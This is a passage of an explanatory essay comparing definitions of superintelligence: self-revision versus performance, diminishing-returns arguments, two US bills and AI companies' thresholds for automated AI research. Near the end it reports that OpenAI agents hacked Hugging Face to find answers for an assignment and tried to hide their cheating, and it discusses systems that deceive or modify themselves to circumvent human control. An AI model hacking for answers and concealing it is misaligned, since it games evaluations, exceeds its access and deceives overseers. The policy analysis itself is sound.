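One reply is that a system needs only the capacity for self-revision, not permission to use it. The locked system could presumably design a better version of itself if the company let it. But then designing AI is one more task at which the system outperforms people, as Good saw it, and self-revision becomes part of a performance standard.

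No completely frozen system could outperform a research field. Over ten years, scientists invent instruments and statistical methods, and sometimes change their minds about what counts as good evidence. A system that couldn't do the same would lose to them on many problems. A superintelligence therefore needs to be able to develop new methods and standards while it works, but it can keep them in temporary notes, so it doesn't need to make lasting changes to itself.

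Requiring continued improvement also has the odd result that a system could lose its level 5 status when its improvement slows, even though it is more capable than ever. Ord thinks this slowdown could plausibly come at the end of an intelligence explosion, after progress has accelerated while AI shortened each cycle of improvement, then continued at a fast but steady exponential rate once the cycles couldn't get any shorter.

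### A program that rewrites itself and levels off

Self-revision isn't sufficient either. A weak program could be able to change anything about itself, including its tests and its way of improving, and still level off as Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler does. If its first revision raises its score from 10 to 15, on a scale where experts score 100, and each later gain is half the one before, it will never score more than 20. Toby Walsh uses the same arithmetic in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to show that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

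Something similar probably applies to today's agents. Ord considers an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, the software around its model, while the model stays the same. Each cycle might take seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly because the scaffold is a small part of what makes the agent capable.

Even if the criterion also required improvement to accelerate, shorter cycles alone could produce that acceleration. Ord proves that, when improvement comes in separate cycles, capability goes to infinity by a finite date if and only if the cycles' total duration is finite and their total gain is infinite. For example, if the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into four years, so a gain of one point per cycle is enough. If every cycle takes a month, capability remains finite at every date, however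 fast the gains grow.

A program could also become faster without acquiring new abilities, so Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as separate possibilities.

Even an explosion in ability might be narrow. Ord gives the example of measuring a system by how long it works between mistakes. If a program that processes invoices improves from 90 percent accuracy to 99 and then 99.9, the average number of invoices per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and at 100 percent it is infinite. This is a kind of explosion, even though the program can still only process invoices.

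Testers couldn't confirm an explosion by watching growth for a limited time. Ord shows that a process could grow by 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months, which looks explosive, and continue this pattern forever without reaching infinity at a finite date.

### What counts as the "self" in a laboratory

Real self-improvement currently involves people. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a million AI agents working on its next model. The agents write code and run experiments, while the researchers set the goals and decide which results to trust. There are at least three candidates for the thing that revises itself:

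- The current model does much of the work, but it doesn't change. It helps to make a different model.
- The series of models does change. However, people have a part in every step, so the series is not revising itself unaided.
- The laboratory as a whole can change its models, methods, tests, staff and goals.

The laboratory best fits the description of a general self-reviser, but a laboratory without any AI would fit it too, because scientists have been revising their own methods and standards of evidence for centuries. If the ability to revise everything were enough for superintelligence, an ordinary university department might already qualify.

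Writers differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term even when humans do almost all the work. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI steadily speeds up the laboratories' work.

Cotra's method of imagining what would happen if all humans stopped working suggests that the "self" could instead be the smallest set of parts that would keep improving if everything outside it stopped. In a laboratory where people still choose the goals, that set probably includes those people. For improvements that need new chips, it also includes chip factories and power stations. The set would shrink as AI took over more of the work.

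This boundary can also move for reasons unrelated to intelligence. An AI might take over approving changes because it has become better at it than the researchers, or because the company wants to save time. In both cases the AI would do more of its own revision, but only in the first would it be more capable.

### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues avoid the question of the self by saying that "self" in "recursive self-improvement" only means that the process refers back to itself, and that one could equally call it "auto-improvement". Only one of their four routes to superintelligence clearly requires self-revision, though the four can happen in parallel and reinforce one another.

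| Route | How it could work | Does the system have to revise itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | No |
| New paradigms | Researchers find a very different architecture or training method | No |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs divide up work, as people do in a company | Not individually, though the group may reorganise itself |
| Recursive improvement | AI does more and more of AI research | Yes, at least in the loose sense |

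The first route doesn't require any system to change itself, which shows why Genewein and colleagues don't make self-revision part of the definition. They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they can run today. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would not amount to superintelligence.

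They also divide recursive improvement into three mechanisms, which they compare with human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes a system's code, design or hardware. "Memetic" improvement produces proofs, tools and data that later systems can learn from, as human culture does. "Cooperative" improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources that a group can use to specialise further. AlphaZero is an example of memetic improvement. It reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same, so even dramatic self-improvement doesn't require a system to redesign itself.

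The defender's best reply is that the other routes may not get far alone. If AI research becomes too hard for people to continue without AI, every superintelligence will result from recursive improvement. Self-improvement would then be a universal cause of superintelligence but not its definition, just as all the fastest runners may have trained hard but are ranked by their times.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

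Thorstad disputes that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence at all, at least in the explosive way that Good imagined. His target is the prediction that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- **Burden of proof.** Growth that fast for that long would be extraordinary, so it requires extraordinary evidence.
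- **Ideas get harder to find.** Regulators in the United States approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **Bottlenecks.** One step that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the whole process.
- **Physical limits.** Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
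- **Weak returns to computing power.** Exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

These reasons matter more for defining superintelligence by self-revision than by performance. If self-improvement usually slows down early, a system could revise itself in every respect and still stop well short of what people mean by superintelligence. The reasons don't count against a definition by performance, since a system could reach that standard slowly.

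Researchers have answered several of these points. To support the claim that ideas become harder to find, Thorstad cites an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, a company could have 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year. Training that many human scientists would take far longer.

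Thorstad would respond that diminishing returns are a feature of the problem, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't remove them. Both points can be true, because the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. If effort grows tenfold in a year and difficulty fivefold, progress becomes twice as fast. If difficulty grows twentyfold instead, progress becomes half as fast. Genewein and colleagues warn that the difference between the two growth rates is hard to measure early on, and that both rates can change.

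A linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, is not good evidence of diminishing returns. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. This doesn't prove Chalmers right, because nobody knows which scale corresponds to the ability to design better AI. The argument about Elo also applies to Go, but it applies to the other tasks only if their measures are logarithmic too.

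The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Genewein and colleagues accept that artificial researchers would have to wait for experiments and for the manufacture of new chips. Ord also thinks it very unlikely that anyone can make improvement cycles arbitrarily short. His model still allows a period of very rapid growth before that limit applies, so a bottleneck could rule out a mathematical singularity without preventing AI from far surpassing people. Yampolskiy (2017), replying to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepted that a singularity might not happen but leaned towards thinking that it would.

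More data on the improvement cycles could help narrow the disagreement. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long each cycle takes, especially for the main stages of training. If the cycles stopped getting shorter but each still improved AI by the same percentage, progress would settle into steady exponential growth. If the percentage gains also kept shrinking, Thorstad's prediction would be coming true.

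## Definitions written into laws and company thresholds

Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence, and the leading AI companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. A court deciding whether to send an engineer to prison has to settle whether performance or self-revision makes a system superintelligent, though philosophers can leave that question open.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

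Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as Stan explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), and a system has to meet only one of them:

- It beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
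- It can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first is a low standard based only on performance. It requires no minimum margin over human performance and doesn't specify which humans to compare against. A system slightly better than a typical adult at most tasks could be superintelligent under this bill, although the Levels of AGI would rate it a Competent AGI at most.

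An earlier version set an even lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, covered any system that could "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's chatbots arguably match a typical adult across a broad range of tasks, so changing "a broad range" to "most" matters a great deal. But nobody can say what "most" means until the bill lists the tasks.

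The second definition concerns one kind of harm. A system that could engineer a pathogen and arrange its release might qualify even if it were bad at everything else. The second definition fits the sponsors' stated purpose better than the first. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control", and a system can outperform people at most tasks and still be under their control.

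The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe several of the six on its list:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
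- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

One trait is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had it, even inside a company.

Some of these traits require very little ability. A poker program deceives its human opponents whenever it bluffs. A weak agent that rewrites its own instructions has modified its own functions, even if the change makes it worse. Courts might read the traits more narrowly because of the words "could lead to", but those words make a criminal law depend on a prediction about future technology.

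A separate part of the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. The sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that in 2023.

### The objection that it bans today's AI

Reason argues that the list of precursors would outlaw leading companies' current systems. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which attributes two of the listed traits to current models: the ability to "automate research to build smarter AI" and the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

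Casar had told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. The pause does apply only above 10²⁵ operations, but the objection still stands because the ban on precursors is separate. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing them, which would partly answer the objection. Removal would be hard for a model whose ability to do AI research comes from its general skill at coding and running experiments.

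The sponsors could also accept the objection and say that today's models are dangerous enough to ban. That would fit their press release, but the precursor list would then be a ban on current frontier AI, and Congress should debate it as one.

Other critics object more to the ban's length than to its wording. Gary Marcus wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and that the country needs an AI agency. He opposed a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone. The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements, and British lawmakers have proposed their own ban, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

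### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a milder law a year earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, including how close it is to superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the systems of concern as ones that can

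1. operate autonomously for long periods,
2. match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and
3. potentially modify themselves to circumvent human control.

This mixed definition requires a system to meet all three conditions. It includes self-modification, but the word "potentially" weakens that requirement considerably, because a system that had never changed itself could qualify if evaluators thought it might do so in the future. The locked system in the previous section, which outperforms a research field but has read-only files, would be a difficult case because an engineer could unlock the files.

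The third condition is also narrower than general self-revision. An agent that invented a much better way to learn while under full human supervision would not meet it, because the agent would have revised itself without circumventing anyone's control.

Neither bill has become law. BillTrack50 lists the evaluation bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. Cappelletti wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the ban "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse if lawmakers don't pass them before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but sponsors can reintroduce them.

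### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories.

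The statement's definition of superintelligence is also a performance standard, but a far more demanding one than the Sanders-Casar bill's. It specifies that a system must outperform all humans "significantly", though it doesn't say by how much. Requiring this on "essentially all" tasks is also much stricter than requiring it on "most". A system that beat typical adults at 60 percent of tasks could be illegal under the bill and still fall far short of the statement's definition.

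The statement would lift its prohibition once there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". Sanders's ban on superintelligence has no such condition, although a draft bill on data centres from his office quotes the statement's wording (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

The vaguer statement may still serve its purpose. People can sign it while disagreeing about borderline systems, because signing doesn't expose anyone to prosecution.

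### Company thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that describe which abilities would require stronger precautions. They revise these documents often, so each wording here is accurate as of its date.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The evidence for "Critical" can be either an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist or several months in which a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

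**Anthropic's** Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 also had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the upper one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic measured progress by effective computing power and estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so the upper threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. The company has since rewritten the policy.

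Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI development. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. For the first threshold, the February 2025 version gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example.

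These thresholds measure how well a model does AI research or how fast the company's models improve, so they count a cycle of improvement that runs through the whole company. None requires a system to change itself, which avoids having to define the "self." A model whose weights never change could therefore cross every threshold by building better models.

Under these versions, the companies judged that several models fell short of a threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI found that GPT-5 was below High for self-improvement, and in November DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its thresholds for AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had already mastered most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement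 within three months. All three models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the thresholds.

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled shows how hard the acceleration thresholds are to apply. Anthropic's 2025 policy specified a doubling, but METR attributed only part of the increase to AI. According to Reason, METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold used effective computing power and a baseline of 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025, the speed-up relative to Anthropic's baseline is larger than METR's figure. METR's estimate is also uncertain enough to include values above and below the threshold.

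### Sorting the definitions

| Definition or threshold | Criterion | When someone could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Performance | After building the system |
| Ban: beats humans in most domains or tasks | Performance | After building the system |
| Ban: could destroy or disempower humanity | Performance at one kind of harm, with autonomy | Partial tests beforehand; full proof only in a catastrophe |
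| Ban: precursor traits | Mixture, with any one trait enough | After building the system, perhaps long before superintelligence |
| Ban: advanced AI | Computing power used in training | Before training |
| Evaluation Act | Autonomy, performance and potential self-revision together | After building the system |
| OpenAI: High | Performance in AI research | Once researchers use the model |
| OpenAI: Critical | Performance in AI research, or pace of progress | After testing an agent, or after months of faster progress |
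| Anthropic (2025): entry-level researcher | Performance and autonomy | After building the system |
| Anthropic (2025): acceleration | Pace of progress | From a forecast, or after a year |
| DeepMind: automation | Performance and autonomy | After building the system |
| DeepMind: acceleration | Pace of progress | After progress has sped up |

Only the two bills mention a system's ability to modify itself. The ban lists it as a warning sign and the evaluation bill as one of three conditions, but neither makes it sufficient for superintelligence.

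### GPT-6.2 Astra under two definitions

GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful test case because its results are uneven. It has mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games but has never met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. It meets the bill's performance definition if it beats humans in most domains or tasks.

The bill's phrase "human cognitive performance" could refer to professionals or to typical adults. A defence lawyer would compare Astra with professionals and conclude that it isn't superintelligent, because it can't do most of Epoch AI's work. A prosecutor could compare it with a typical adult, who couldn't do most of that work either. The professional comparison seems more sensible for a word like "superintelligence", and by that standard Astra is legal.

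The first precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Agents at OpenAI already write and run experiments, so Astra has the trait if automating part of the process is enough. Astra probably doesn't automate the whole process, since people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. If "automate" means the whole process, Astra's status would depend more on "greatly accelerate", for which the bill sets no numerical threshold.

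The bill could also ban Astra because of another trait. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. If testers showed that Astra could do the same, the bill would ban it regardless of what it contributed to research. So the bill would probably make Astra illegal, even though Astra probably doesn't meet its definition of superintelligence.

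### Triggering too early or too late

Early thresholds rely on something people can measure before a dangerous ability appears. Training computation is the clearest example, because a company can estimate it before training starts. But computation is a proxy for ability, and a worse one as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4 × 10²². A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not cover the new model, but would still cover large models that posed little danger.

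Late thresholds measure what people worry about, but they may leave no time to respond. If OpenAI waited for three months of progress at five times the 2024 rate before calling a model Critical, AI would by then have advanced as much as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate. The framework's other test, for a superhuman research scientist, could be met sooner, but applying it requires comparing the agent with the best researchers at open-ended work, which is among the hardest things to evaluate.

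Using forecasts is a compromise. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to act on a projected acceleration instead of waiting a year to observe one. The drawback is that the company making the projection has a commercial interest in continuing.

False alarms are a bigger problem when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and an early test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so about 84 percent of its alarms would be false. That rate could be acceptable if an alarm led to a week of further testing, but it would be very hard to justify if an alarm led to prosecution.

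The evaluation bill can use a loose phrase such as "potentially self-modify" because its main purpose is to find out what systems can do. The Sanders-Casar bill needs more precise definitions because it carries prison sentences, but the traits it penalizes are defined just as loosely. Its sponsors could keep the early warning by having the precursor traits trigger inspections, and limit criminal penalties to cases where someone defies an order to stop or a system meets a much clearer definition of superintelligence.

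Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. The Sanders-Casar bill uses that term once without defining it, so the new bill would need its own definition. If the definition covered only systems that design their successors with no human involved, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. A definition that included any AI that helps build better AI would cover the coding agents that laboratories use every day.
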